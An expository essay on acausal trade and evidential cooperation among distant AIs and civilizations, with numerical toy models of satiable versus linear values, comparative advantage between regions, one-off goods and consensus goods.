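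The regions must also be able to shift production in the right direction. If each region were much better at producing what its own AI valued, both AIs might already be doing the best they could, even though the rates differed. The same test applies to agents that differ in how soon they want to use their resources.

Treutlein also observes that an agent that has served only itself can often start helping others with almost no loss to itself. The economist Robin Hanson calls this "marginal charity". This is true of S but not of L, which loses a full widget-unit with the first galaxy it gives up.

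The size of the gains depends on how quickly the satiable value flattens out. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has ten units of resources and a linear value, while Bob has five units and a value that grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. Acting alone, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends 1.85 units on Bob's value. Alice then gets 11.3, a gain of 13%, and Bob gets 3.85, a gain of 22%. The gains are larger at the Nash solution in the two-region case, 64% for L and 51% for S. Bob has less to offer than S because his last unit of resources is still worth a lot to him.

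If both values have diminishing returns, each side can make concessions while losing little of what it values. Two AIs that value different things but share S's kind of utility function would each get 6.91 by acting alone and 12.43 by dividing both regions equally.

### Values that might satiate region by region

Oesterheld's suffering reducer and art lover are both in S's position, with little left to improve in their own worlds. Each could do more for their own value with a little of the other's resources than with the last of their own. The suffering in the art lover's world comes from things like wars, loneliness and blood sports. The gain would be smaller if she found some of these interesting in themselves, because reducing them would then remove something she values.

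The suffering reducer also shows that a value can be satiable in resources even if it is linear in what it counts. The reducer may care as much about the last suffering being as about the first, but additional galaxies stop helping because a region contains only so much suffering to relieve. Any value about looking after things that already exist in a region could satiate in the same way.

Other values might be nearly satisfied by a modest amount of something in each region. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* imagines a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly the best future they could have had. These groups live in the same region and can negotiate. For distant civilizations to make a similar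 bargain, the people with common-sense views would have to want a good society in every region, including those they will never see.

Many satiable values don't meet this condition. People's desires for food and shelter satiate quickly, but a distant galaxy can't feed or house them. Other values can be satisfied from anywhere in the universe, but only once, like the wish for a theorem to be proved somewhere. Oesterheld describes a civilization of superb mathematicians who care only about new mathematical knowledge. An AI with 1,000 galaxies would struggle to help them, since it couldn't tell what they already knew and they would probably find most of the interesting results themselves.

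S's value therefore has to extend to every region and yet satiate separately in each, which makes it a rather special kind of value.

### Two kinds of resource

Even linear values can gain from cooperation if there is more than one kind of resource. Oesterheld shows this with his three-player cake game, superrational cake cutting, in which the players own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake. The same numbers work for three civilizations that own metals, which they use for building, and starlight, which they use for power:

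| Civilization | Owns | Value of one unit of metals | Value of one unit of starlight | Utility alone | Utility with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 metals, 1 starlight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 starlight | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 metals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Civilization 2 owns only starlight, which it values least. If it spends one unit on civilization 1's values and two on civilization 3's, and civilization 3 spends its metals on civilization 2's values, all three are better off, even though civilization 1 has not changed its behaviour.

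Other divisions also benefit everyone, and at least one is better than this one. If three units of starlight served civilization 1's values, one unit of metals served civilization 2's, and one unit of each resource served civilization 3's, the utilities would be 6, 4 and 2.

The civilizations also have to agree on who does what. They could reach the same utilities of 5, 4 and 2 if civilization 1 instead spent its metals on civilization 2's values and civilization 3 spent its metals on civilization 1's. But if civilization 1 followed the first plan and civilization 3 the second, both units of metals would serve civilization 1 and civilization 2 would get nothing. Treutlein thinks this ambiguity is unlikely in practice. It requires two agents to have exactly the same trade-off over a range of choices, and it disappears if trade-offs change smoothly enough.

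The example also shows why fixed weights cannot guarantee that everyone gains. Unless there is a tie, maximizing a weighted sum of utilities gives all of each resource to the civilization with the highest weighted value for it. There are only two resources, metals and starlight, so at least one of the three civilizations gets nothing. With equal weights, civilization 2 gets both units of metals and civilization 1 gets all four units of starlight. Their utilities rise to 8 each, and civilization 3's falls from 1 to 0.

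Weights of 1, ½ and 2 do produce ties. The weighted sum is 12 both when the civilizations get 6, 4 and 2 and when civilization 3 gets everything and the other two get nothing. These weights allow a division that benefits everyone but don't single it out, so the civilizations would need another rule to choose it.

Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist if expected gains change continuously with the weights. The gains do change continuously in the two-region case, where raising S's weight from 101 to 102 gives it one more galaxy in each region. Satiable values can therefore make a compromise easier to specify as well as more rewarding.

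### Certain and uncertain galaxies

Agents with different returns also differ in how they treat risk. Bostrom (2024) remarks in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather have one galaxy for their goals with certainty than a 1% chance of 100. L would be indifferent between the two. In an otherwise empty region, S would get a value of 0.69 from the certain galaxy but an expected value of only 0.046 from the gamble, so it would value the certain galaxy about 15 times as much as the gamble.

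This can create a gain even where there was none before. Suppose again that S cares only about the universe-wide total, so its utility is the logarithm of one plus the total number of galaxies serving its value. Its attempt to settle region B has an even chance of securing all 1,000 galaxies or none, while L's 1,000 galaxies are safe. Acting alone, S has an expected utility of 3.45.

If L used 100 of its galaxies for S's value whatever happened, and S used all of region B for widgets if it succeeded, S would be certain of 4.62. L could expect 1,400 widget-units (900 + 500) instead of 1,000. In effect, L would be insuring S, and neither would need to find out how the other's settlement had gone.

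In a large universe, however, S may not need insurance. If a million AIs with S's value each faced an independent gamble of this kind, about half would succeed, so the total number of galaxies serving their value would be almost certain. Only risks shared by many regions, such as uncertainty about physics, would remain. An AI whose value satiates separately in each region would still be averse to risk in each one, because success in one region cannot make up for having nothing in another.

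Bostrom takes the preference for the certain galaxy as a sign that human values are satiable, but he gives no experimental evidence for it. The preference may mostly reflect what people want for their own civilization, which would have a 99% chance of ending up with nothing if it took the gamble. It is weaker evidence of how they would want distant regions to be used. Rich people also don't obviously run out of uses for money. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what they would earn at a 5% return. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly increase the share people spend on altruistic ends.

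### Whether reflection would make values linear

Most of these gains disappear if all values are linear in resources, though the gains from different kinds of resource remain. Forethought considers linear values plausible and gives two theoretical arguments for them.

One argument for linear theories of population ethics is that the value of doing good here shouldn't depend on how much good there is in distant galaxies or was in the distant past. Among theories that satisfy some standard technical axioms, only those that are linear in population size, at a given level of wellbeing, meet this condition.

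S's value has the property only between regions. What happens in region B doesn't affect the worth of a galaxy in region A, but within a region, the second hundred galaxies count for less than the first. Someone persuaded by the argument would ask why a boundary created by the expansion of space should matter to ethics, and it is hard to think of a good answer. So a value defined like S's seems unlikely to survive much reflection. The suffering reducer's value could survive, because it can be linear in the amount of suffering relieved even though there is only so much suffering to relieve.

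The other argument is that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that our biosphere may be one of very many. If a billion galaxies elsewhere already serve some value, and utility is the logarithm of the total, then the thousandth galaxy an AI adds is worth 99.9999% as much as the first, so the AI would act as if utility were linear.

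This is a good argument about values that depend on a universe-wide total, but those values offered no gain in the two-region case apart from insurance. The argument doesn't apply to values that satiate separately in each region, because what exists elsewhere doesn't affect how much each region needs.

The gain doesn't depend on the logarithm, which might seem an unrealistic choice because it rises without limit. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls views on which value grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit less plausible than views on which it has one. Suppose instead that S gets *g*/(*g* + 10) from *g* galaxies in a region, so it can never get more than 1 from any one region. Acting alone, it gets 0.99. With 100 galaxies in each region, it gets 1.82, and L still gets 1,800.

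A more serious difficulty is that an agent can have several values. Forethought argues that anyone with even a weak linear preference will satisfy their other preferences first, then spend nearly everything on the linear one. In its example, someone with $100 trillion gets square-root returns from basic goods and a small linear benefit from simulations of herself, so she spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on simulations.

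Suppose S also cares about some linear good, and each galaxy devoted to it adds 0.01 to S's utility. Acting alone, S would use 99 galaxies for its satiable value and 901 for the linear one, for a total utility of 13.6. It could no longer give up most of its region without losing much utility.

A bargain is still possible. If L used 99 galaxies for S's satiable value and S used 300 for widgets, S would get 15.2 and L would get 1,201. But L would gain only 201 widget-units, compared with 800 when S had no linear value. A small linear preference can therefore greatly reduce what a satiable AI can offer. Forethought says it is "massively uncertain" which preferences people will have in the long run.

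### Who would control the galaxies

Forethought also argues that agents with satiable values may end up with few resources because they would be less willing to take risks for large rewards, such as giving up secure resources near Earth for more distant ones that others might already occupy. Forethought therefore expects them to trade most of their resources to agents with linear values. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly predicts that, if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. These preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might want ever more blissful copies of himself, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake.

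This is partly the result of a good bargain. In the 100-galaxy division, only 200 of the 2,000 galaxies serve S's value, yet S is better off than when it had 1,000. But linear and satiable agents that share a region can make such bargains directly. If they have done so everywhere, and the same number of galaxies serves each satiable value in every region, the exchange rates are already equal and acausal cooperation adds nothing. Acausal cooperation has more to offer an AI that controls a whole region and has had nobody there to trade with.

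The gain also depends on how many regions satiable AIs control. Suppose that out of 100 regions with 1,000 galaxies each, 99 belong to AIs like L and one belongs to S. Acting alone, the linear AIs get 99,000 widget-units in total. They will not accept less, so at most 1,000 galaxies can serve S's value across all the regions, or ten in each. S would accept much less, since even a tenth of a galaxy in each region would raise its utility from 6.91 to 9.53. Each linear AI would therefore use at most 1% of its galaxies differently, and the linear AIs together would gain at most about 1% more widgets.

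More generally, when all regions are the same size, the share of its galaxies that a linear AI would give up in such a bargain is at most the share of regions that satiable AIs control. If they control half the regions, the limit is 500 galaxies. Bostrom suggests that it could be technically easier to give a superintelligence a highly satiable goal than to align it fully with what humans want. If so, civilizations that could manage only the easier task would increase the number of satiable AIs, which can give up most of a region while losing little of what they value.

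## Making what one's own region produces best

Two AIs with linear values, which never satiate, can both gain from trade if each one's region is good at producing what the other wants. They would gain nothing by swapping identical galaxies. *Universes can specialize* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that an AI should work out what its cooperators in all universes value, find the good that its own universe can best supply, and fill the universe with it, even if its own goal has no use for that good. Other universes would then supply what the AI wants, provided that their owners reason the same way.

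The post assumes that acausal cooperation works. Stein-Perlman doesn't claim that its thesis is new. Anthony DiGiovanni, who doubts that ECL should guide anyone's actions today, told Stein-Perlman offhand that people working on acausal trade already agreed with it, at least as a baseline policy that other economic considerations might modify.

### Widgets and diamonds

Suppose that two AIs control 1,000 galaxies each. The one in region A wants widgets and the one in region B wants diamonds, a stand-in for any other good. Each galaxy can make one or the other:

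| Yield of one galaxy | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| If it makes widgets | 10 | 500 |
| If it makes diamonds | 1,000 | 20 |

If each AI makes what its own owner wants, A's owner gets 10,000 widgets and B's owner gets 20,000 diamonds. If each instead makes what its region produces best, region A produces 1,000,000 diamonds and region B produces 500,000 widgets. Both owners then have 50 times as much of what they want, although region A contains no widgets.

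One reader objected that division of labour depends on moving goods to the people who want them. Stein-Perlman replied that the basic case does require people to care about goods in other universes, that is, to have universe-wide values. The AIs don't need to repay each other directly.

Economists call this kind of difference comparative advantage. It depends on what a region must give up to make a good, so both sides can gain even if one region is better at everything. Suppose a galaxy in region B could make 2,000 diamonds instead of 20. It would then outproduce a galaxy in region A at both goods. But it would give up only 4 diamonds to make a widget, compared with 100 in region A.

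| Use of the galaxies | Widgets | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI serves itself | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |
| A makes only diamonds, B makes only widgets | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A makes only diamonds, B uses 260 galaxies for widgets and 740 for diamonds | 130,000 | 2,480,000 |

B's owner would now lose half its diamonds under complete specialization. The Nash bargaining solution, in the last row, gives A's owner 13 times as many widgets as before and B's owner 24% more diamonds.

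### Prices and weights

The AIs in these examples act like traders, each making sure that it benefits. Stein-Perlman suggests in a footnote that they might instead all maximize one compromise utility function. Comparative advantage may not matter then, especially if the function is roughly linear. Each AI would use the agreed weights to score the possible uses of its own galaxies and choose the best, without considering what other regions produce well.

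In the original example, the two AIs could choose very different exchange rates and still get the 50-fold gain. Suppose a widget counts for as much as *r* diamonds. Region A makes diamonds if 10*r* is less than 1,000, and region B makes widgets if 500*r* is more than 20, so both AIs specialize at any *r* between 0.04 and 100. Even an AI that wrongly counted its own values double would get the gain, though it would miss every advantage smaller than twofold.

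The approaches give different results if region B is better at producing both goods. With *r* below 4, both regions make only diamonds and A's owner gets nothing. With *r* between 4 and 100, region B makes only widgets, and its owner loses half its diamonds. With *r* above 100, neither region makes diamonds. Maximizing the sum allows a division that benefits both owners only when *r* is exactly 4. Every division of region B then gives the same sum, so the AIs need another rule to choose one. The civilizations with metals and starlight had the same problem.

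This problem would be smaller with many regions whose yields vary. A small change in *r* would then switch only a few regions from one good to the other, so the cooperators could adjust the totals finely. Comparative advantage would still matter when the AIs chose the weights, because weights that ignore what each region can produce may leave some owners worse off.

### Competition from similar regions

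An AI can't expect much reward for making something that others in its universe could also make with few resources, even if somebody values it highly. In Stein-Perlman's example, Alice highly values having a particular QR code somewhere in the AI's universe. Other cooperators there could make the code too, and their competition would drive the reward down until it only covered the resources used to make it.

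The same pressure applies to diamonds. Suppose there are 99 regions like A, all owned by widget AIs, and only one like B, with its original yields. If the widget AIs all make widgets, they get 990,000. If they all make diamonds instead, they get only the 500,000 widgets from region B, so complete specialization loses them almost half their widgets.

In a competitive market, the widget AIs would bid against each other until they were giving 100 diamonds for each widget, which is how many diamonds they could make instead of one widget. B's owner would get 50 million diamonds for its 500,000 widgets. Making that many diamonds would take 50,000 of the widget AIs' 99,000 galaxies, and the remaining 49,000 would make 490,000 widgets. The widget total would be 990,000, the same as before, and B's owner would get the entire gain.

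A compromise doesn't have to follow the market price. If the widget AIs used 10,000 of their galaxies for diamonds, B's owner would have 500 times as many diamonds as it could make alone, and the widget total would rise by 40%. Even then, each widget AI would use about 900 of its 1,000 galaxies for widgets. Stein-Perlman predicts that our universe will be mostly filled with "diamonds" if people get acausal trade mostly right. Widget-lovers here would benefit from that only if universes that excel at widgets were common or productive enough to replace the widgets that universes like ours stop making.

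Another commenter argued that competition would make complete specialization very rare, because a society that specializes for others lowers its own reward, and societies with lower rewards are less likely to exist. The commenter assumes, as a causal decision theorist would, that a society's choices don't affect the reward it gets from other universes. Even on that assumption, the argument would apply more strongly to societies with nearby rivals than to an AI that already controls its whole region.

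### How much regions differ

The 50-fold difference in the example is invented. Stein-Perlman expects astronomical gains, but mainly from universes very unlike ours, many of them not made of atoms. Emery Cooper, another researcher Stein-Perlman consulted, also finds it plausible that universes with different laws of physics would have strong comparative advantages.

The case is much weaker for regions of our own universe that are too far away to reach. If they have the same physics and much the same pattern of galaxies, as cosmologists generally believe, 1,000 galaxies in one region should yield about as many widgets as 1,000 in another. There may be local differences, and one commenter's best candidate was the density of independently evolved intelligent species, which would matter to anyone who values such species.

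A small advantage also makes cooperation worthwhile only if the AIs' decisions match closely. In the two-agent model, an AI with a 50-fold advantage gains from cooperating if its choice raises the probability that the other cooperates by just over two percentage points. If each region were only 5% better at making the other AI's good, the choice would have to raise that probability by more than 95 points.

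Even large differences between regions create no gains from trade if each region is already best at producing what its owner wants. Oesterheld points out that his paperclip queen may have become good at making paperclips through motivation and experience, and that she will be worse at serving the staple king if she doesn't know exactly what he wants. For both reasons, an AI has some advantage at pursuing its own goals. Evolved beings may also come to value things their own surroundings supply, which would further reduce the mismatch between what a region produces best and what its owner wants.

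*Acausal Trade*, a page in LessWrong's wiki, describes two agents, one whose goal depends mostly on time and one whose goal depends mostly on space. Each lands by chance in an environment rich in time or one rich in space. Suppose both environments are equally likely, and an agent can produce 10 units for a goal that suits its environment but only 1 for a goal that doesn't. If each agent serves only its own goal, each can expect 5.5 units. If an agent in the wrong environment serves the other's goal instead, each can expect 10. An agent in the right environment doesn't have to change anything, and one in the wrong environment gives up only one unit.

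Identical regions could also specialize if production became more efficient with scale. Oesterheld imagines agents who all want knowledge, fun, happiness and technology, and who might do better if one focused on knowledge and another on fun than if each pursued only its own mix. He doubts that people who cooperate acausally should specialize much at present, because money and political influence are useful for almost any goal. That reason is good for a civilization still gathering resources, but weaker for an AI that already controls its galaxies and has to decide what to make of them.

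### Learning what distant civilizations want

An AI needs some reason to think that strangers want diamonds before it can make diamonds for them. Stein-Perlman expects civilizations with mature technology to simulate other universes to find out what their inhabitants value. An AI could start from different laws of physics, work out which of them permit life, and study what the resulting civilizations come to want. It would also have to weight the results by how common each kind of universe is, which it can't determine from simulation alone.

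The AI may be able to learn about other agents without fully simulating them. *Acausal Trade* notes that an agent can also predict others analytically, or infer things about them from their similarity to itself. The AI can learn only a little from its own values about which values arise elsewhere. A comment on Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) describes one's own values as a single sample among countless others.

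CLR considers a detailed model of the compromise function much too noisy and effortful to consult for every decision, and recommends rules of thumb, such as helping others considerably when doing so requires little sacrifice. This is sensible advice for people, but an AI with 1,000 galaxies could use ten of them for research and lose only 1% of its widgets, a small loss if the research revealed a 50-fold gain.

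But an AI that relies on ECL would have to be careful about what it learned. Knowing what others want would make it easier to help them, but if the AI also learned what they had decided, it could lose its reason to help, because its own choice would no longer be evidence about theirs.

Oesterheld's "donation ladder" shows how this can happen through reasoning alone. Many similar players stand in a line, and each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself. If they don't know their positions, each should give, because there is probably a player before her who will make the same choice. If they do know, the first player has nobody before her and takes the $2. The second player predicts this and also takes $2, and so on down the line. Everyone then gets $2, which is better for the first player but worse for all the others, who would have received $5 if everyone had given. An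 updateless player would give even if she knew her position.

Mistakes about what others want could waste a lot of resources. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of our values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. An AI that made a similar mistake about diamonds could fill 1,000 galaxies with something nobody wanted.

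Oesterheld thinks values are less fragile than that. He would much prefer a world of repetitive happiness to one full of suffering, though he admits his own values may influence this judgment. He also points out that Yudkowsky was concerned with getting an AI to care about human values, whereas an AI that cooperates acausally already has a reason to care and lacks only information.

The AI also doesn't have to match the values of any particular civilization. A near miss will benefit someone else if the values of evolved civilizations fill a compact part of the space of possible values, but it may benefit nobody if they form small clusters with empty space between them. Oesterheld has no data on how values are distributed, but he guesses that many of the gaps between cultures on Earth are accidents of history and that a large enough universe would fill them. With slightly different luck, for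 example, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan.

The larger the advantage, the less certain the AI needs to be about which good to produce. Suppose that the AIs in the original example are perfectly correlated, that each has a probability *q* of identifying the right good, and that the wrong good is worthless. A's owner can expect 500,000*q* widgets from cooperating and 10,000 from serving itself, so it should cooperate if *q* is more than 2%. With a 5% advantage, *q* would have to be more than 95%.

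Errors and weak correlation both reduce the gain, and their effects multiply. If *q* is 50% and cooperating makes the other AI 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate, the 50-fold gain falls to 15-fold (50 × 0.5 × 0.6). Mistakes that do harm reduce the gain much more. If a wrong good is as bad for its recipients as the right one is good, *q* must exceed 51% even with a 50-fold advantage and perfect correlation, and no advantage can bring the threshold below 50%. An AI that isn't sure whether the recipients would love or hate a good should therefore not make it.

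### Goods that someone wants only once

Not every cooperator wants as much of a good as possible. Stein-Perlman mentions people who might want a small structure in many universes, or a whole small universe used in some particular way. If about 10% of universes were far better than the rest at making most goods, the other 90% might mostly serve unusual wishes like these, because that would be their comparative advantage. Cooper expects some value systems to care about diversity within each universe, which may take fairly few resources.

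If someone wants one structure in every region, each AI can build one. It is harder to satisfy someone who wants just one structure, anywhere. Oesterheld's example is a value that calls for at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, somewhere in the multiverse. The hypothesis was open when he wrote, but it was proved in November 2026, so that value is already satisfied.

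The example still shows why such goods require coordination. An AI can't tell how much its own proof would add without knowing whether anyone else has one, so it can't use the shared sum to decide whether to start work. If all the AIs reason alike, they may all do the work or all leave it to others.

"Platonia five", the puzzle in which exactly five of twenty people must send in their names to win, shows the difficulty at its worst. If everyone sends a name with probability *p*, a given player wins only if she sends hers and exactly four of the other 19 send theirs. The probability of this is

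*p* × 3,876 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵,

where 3,876 is the number of ways to choose four players from 19. The best *p* is the one that maximizes *p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁵, which is 5/20, or 1/4. This gives the group its 20% chance of success and each player about a 5% chance of being one of the winners. If they could agree on which five should send their names, they would be certain to get the money, and each would have a 25% chance before the names were chosen. In Hofstadter's original version, where exactly one of twenty players must ask for the prize, the best probability is 1/20, and it succeeds about 38% of the time.

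The odds are poor because one name too many is as bad as one too few. For a good that someone wants at least once, extra copies only waste resources. Suppose that 1,000 AIs could each carry out a project at a cost of one galaxy, and that completing it at least once would be worth 1,000 galaxies to the cooperators. If they all did it, the cost would cancel the benefit. If each did it with probability *p*, the expected net benefit, measured in galaxies, would be

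1,000 × (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰) − 1,000*p*.

The expected net benefit is highest, at 992 galaxies, when *p* is about 0.7%. On average, seven AIs would then do the project, and the chance that none did would be about one in a thousand. If the AIs could appoint a single AI to do it, the net benefit would be 999 galaxies.

Oesterheld recommends the same approach for a more exotic case. He imagines a small chance that some hard-to-find method could reprogram parts of the multiverse. The method would draw on a shared pool of resources, which one discoverer could exhaust alone. He recommends that each civilization decide at random whether to search in earnest or not at all.

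The calculation depends on knowing roughly how many others could do the job. If there were only 100 AIs and each still used a probability of 0.7%, there would be about a 50% chance that none of them did the project. AIs that are unsure of the number should therefore use a higher probability when duplicating the project would waste few resources and leaving it undone would be a large loss.

Players can do better if one choice stands out, which economists call a Schelling point. Oesterheld's example is a room where someone wants a window open. The person sitting nearest usually opens it because she has the shortest walk, and even this trivial saving is enough to settle who should act.

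Differences between regions could help distant AIs in a similar way. An AI can't know that it is the best placed to carry out a project, but it may be able to estimate how its circumstances compare with others'. In the case with 1,000 AIs, each could do the project only if it judged itself among the best-placed 0.7%. About seven would still act on average, but they would be the ones that could do it with the fewest resources. This works only if the AIs judge their positions accurately and largely independently. If they all made the same mistake, they might all act, or none might.

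An AI that only wants to make as many widgets as possible might prefer to ignore values that require this much coordination. Oesterheld warns that if the AI leaves those values out of the compromise, it should expect other AIs to find reasons to leave out widgets.

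## Shifting resources to goods that many civilizations value

Consensus goods are those that many agents with otherwise different values all value at least a little. An idiosyncratic good, such as widgets, matters to only one agent or a few. A proof that someone wants produced once, anywhere, is about as narrow as a good can be. If an AI that values widgets makes diamonds for strangers, it gains only if others make widgets. If it instead makes a consensus good that it also values, it gains a little from its own galaxies and a little from every other region that makes the same good.

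Forethought's paper on moral public goods shows how these small gains can add up. Imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", the paper's name for whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Everyone's utility is linear in both goods, and a galaxy of self-simulations is worth 1,000 times as much to its owner as a galaxy of consensium. If they all make self-simulations, each gets 1 unit of utility. If they all make consensium, each gets a thousandth of a unit from every one of the million galaxies, or 1,000 units in total.

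The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term *moral public goods* for things that people want to exist for moral reasons and benefit from no matter who pays. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him and that its relief would benefit him equally whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to contribute if everyone else did, but not otherwise.

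### One ruler or ten billion people

Forethought's more detailed model adds a third kind of good, basic needs, which satiate quickly. Person *i* has the utility function

*u*ᵢ = √*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x*ᵢ is what she spends on her own basic needs, *y*ᵢ is what she spends on self-simulations, and *g* is what everyone together spends on consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion. It belongs either to a single ruler or, in equal shares, to ten billion people:

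| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole ruler | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| Ten billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The sole ruler is the person with $100 trillion from the earlier example. Like anyone else acting alone, she spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on self-simulations. A dollar spent on self-simulations adds 0.025 to her utility, while a dollar spent on consensium adds only five trillionths.

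If the ten billion people coordinate, each dollar a person gives up for consensium comes with a dollar from each of the others. Together these add 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to her utility. That is twice what a dollar spent on self-simulations adds, and more than another dollar spent on basic needs adds once she has spent $100 on them. With fewer than five billion people, consensium would add less than self-simulations even with perfect coordination.

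Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, but someone who kept her $10,000 for herself while everyone else paid would get 755. Governments solve this free-rider problem by taxing people. Forethought looked for a voluntary alternative but didn't find a reliable one. One candidate is a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. In the paper's model, with 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as self-simulations, the contract would give each person about $900 of value for $1. Yet it has only a 0.001% chance of taking effect, because almost everyone would rather be among the 10% who don't sign.

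### Why distant cooperators cannot free-ride

Civilizations that will never meet can't tax each other or sign contracts, but they may be able to cooperate without enforcement. The free rider expects 755 only if she treats other people's payments as fixed. If everyone reasons alike and she accepts evidential decision theory, her decision to keep the money is evidence that everyone else will keep theirs. She should then expect 260 from keeping it and 505 from paying, so she has reason to pay even if nobody enforces it.

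Under ECL, a sole ruler should also buy consensium, although in the table he buys none because he has nobody to share the payment with. Suppose that ten billion such rulers reason alike in different regions, each with $100 trillion and each wanting simulations only of himself. Each dollar one ruler spends on consensium is then evidence that the others each spend a dollar on it too. Together, those ten billion dollars add 0.05 to his utility, while his dollar alone would add five trillionths. He should spend $100 on basic needs and everything else on consensium. Forethought therefore thinks the distribution of power on Earth would matter much less under ECL than it does for coordination among people who can meet.

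An agent's choice to make an idiosyncratic good also has company, because some distant agents may want the same thing. Forethought therefore compares the two by the ratio

number of correlated agents who share the consensus value / number of correlated agents who share the idiosyncratic value.

An agent should switch to producing a consensus good, one that many civilizations value, if the multiplier on that good is large enough to make up for how much less the agent values it. The multiplier should weight each agent by its resources and by how much one's own decision to switch changes the probability that that agent will switch too.

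Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. This is most plausible for someone who values only her own consumption, because nobody else shares that value, so the ratio's denominator counts only her. Even if her choice made each of the others only one percentage point more likely to follow, 500 billion of them would bring her to the break-even point in the model above.

### When the AI would stop making widgets

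So far, the AI with 1,000 galaxies has cared only about widgets. No multiplier could lead such an AI to make consensium for its own sake. It would gain from making consensium in exchange for widgets made elsewhere only if regions differed in what they produce well. Oesterheld notes that agents with only idiosyncratic preferences lose from a compromise that moves resources to common concerns.

Suppose instead that the AI also values consensium, but values a galaxy of it only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of widgets. If it acted alone, it would still convert all 1,000 galaxies to widgets, because the value of each good grows linearly with the number of galaxies, so every galaxy is worth more as widgets.

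Suppose that for every AI that wants widgets there are *M* agents who value consensium, counting the widget AIs, and that each agent has 1,000 galaxies and they all reason alike. If they all pursue their idiosyncratic goods, the universe contains 1,000 widget-units for each widget AI. If they all make consensium, it contains 1,000*M* galaxies of consensium for each widget AI, which the AI values as much as *M* widget-units. The AI should therefore switch when *M* exceeds 1,000. In general, it should switch when *M* exceeds the ratio of the value it places on a galaxy of its own good to the value it places on a galaxy of consensium.

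The AI switches completely, making only widgets at a multiplier of 999 and none at 1,001. Uncertainty about the multiplier would not lead it to split its galaxies between the two goods, because both values are linear and the option with the higher expected return is therefore better for every galaxy. At a multiplier of 10,000, the AI ends up ten times better off than if everyone had kept to their own goods, though agents like it no longer make any widgets.

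How much an agent cares about the consensus good also matters less than one might expect. An AI that valued consensium half as much as widgets would switch to producing consensium at a multiplier of 2. At any multiplier above 1,000, it would behave identically to a much more selfish AI that valued consensium a thousandth as much as widgets. Forethought concludes that the content of the shared values may matter more than how highly people rank them.

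However, the multiplier has a limit. Widget AIs count in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If they make up one in 500 of the agents who share the consensus value, and all agents have equal resources, the multiplier cannot exceed 500 unless the AI's choice is better evidence about the other agents than about widget AIs. With the multiplier capped at 500, the AI would keep making widgets. Simple goals probably recur more often across a large universe than complicated ones, so an AI with a simple goal may have less reason to switch.

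### Values tied to ways of reasoning

The discussion so far assumes that the AI's decision is equally good evidence about what everyone else will decide. But if minds that want widgets also tend to reason in a distinctive way, its decision will be better evidence about other widget AIs than about the rest. The paper's authors disagree about how closely idiosyncratic values and decision procedures are linked, and therefore about how large the multiplier is.

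If one in 10,000 of the agents who value consensium is a widget AI, the multiplier is 1 + 9,999*r*, where *r* is how strongly the AI's choice correlates with a stranger's, relative to its correlation with another widget AI's. The multiplier is 10,000 when *r* is 1, but about 101 when *r* is 0.01, in which case the AI keeps making widgets. For the multiplier to pass 1,000, *r* must be at least about 0.1.

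Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10% as informative about people with different values as they are about people who share his. He considers people who want to create good things in the long-term future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering there. The argument for cooperating is nearly the same for both groups, which suggests that a decision in one is good evidence about decisions in the other. But a person learns how others respond to such arguments mostly by watching people, and those most like him may also share his values. There is no comparable estimate for an AI that wants widgets, and the figure could be far lower.

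Producing consensus goods can be worthwhile even when correlations between agents are too weak to support exchanges of idiosyncratic goods. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives a toy model with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share a given agent's values. Each agent can defect by taking $1 for its own values, or cooperate by producing $3 that is spread evenly over everyone's. An agent's choice makes others more likely to choose the same, by 0.2 percentage points for those who share its values and 0.1 for the rest. It can therefore expect about $30 for its values from cooperating and $21 from defecting. If the 0.1 fell to 0.05, cooperating would bring only about $15. Having rarer values would not help, because a value with fewer holders also receives a smaller share of each $3.

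A consensus good doesn't have to be divided among the civilizations that value it. If widget AIs were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the AI would pass the multiplier of 1,000 once *r* exceeded about a thousandth. The rarer an agent's idiosyncratic value, the weaker its correlation with strangers can be for compromise to be worthwhile. This is a considerable advantage because the size of the correlation ratio is "highly contested", according to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*.

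### Goods that serve several values at once

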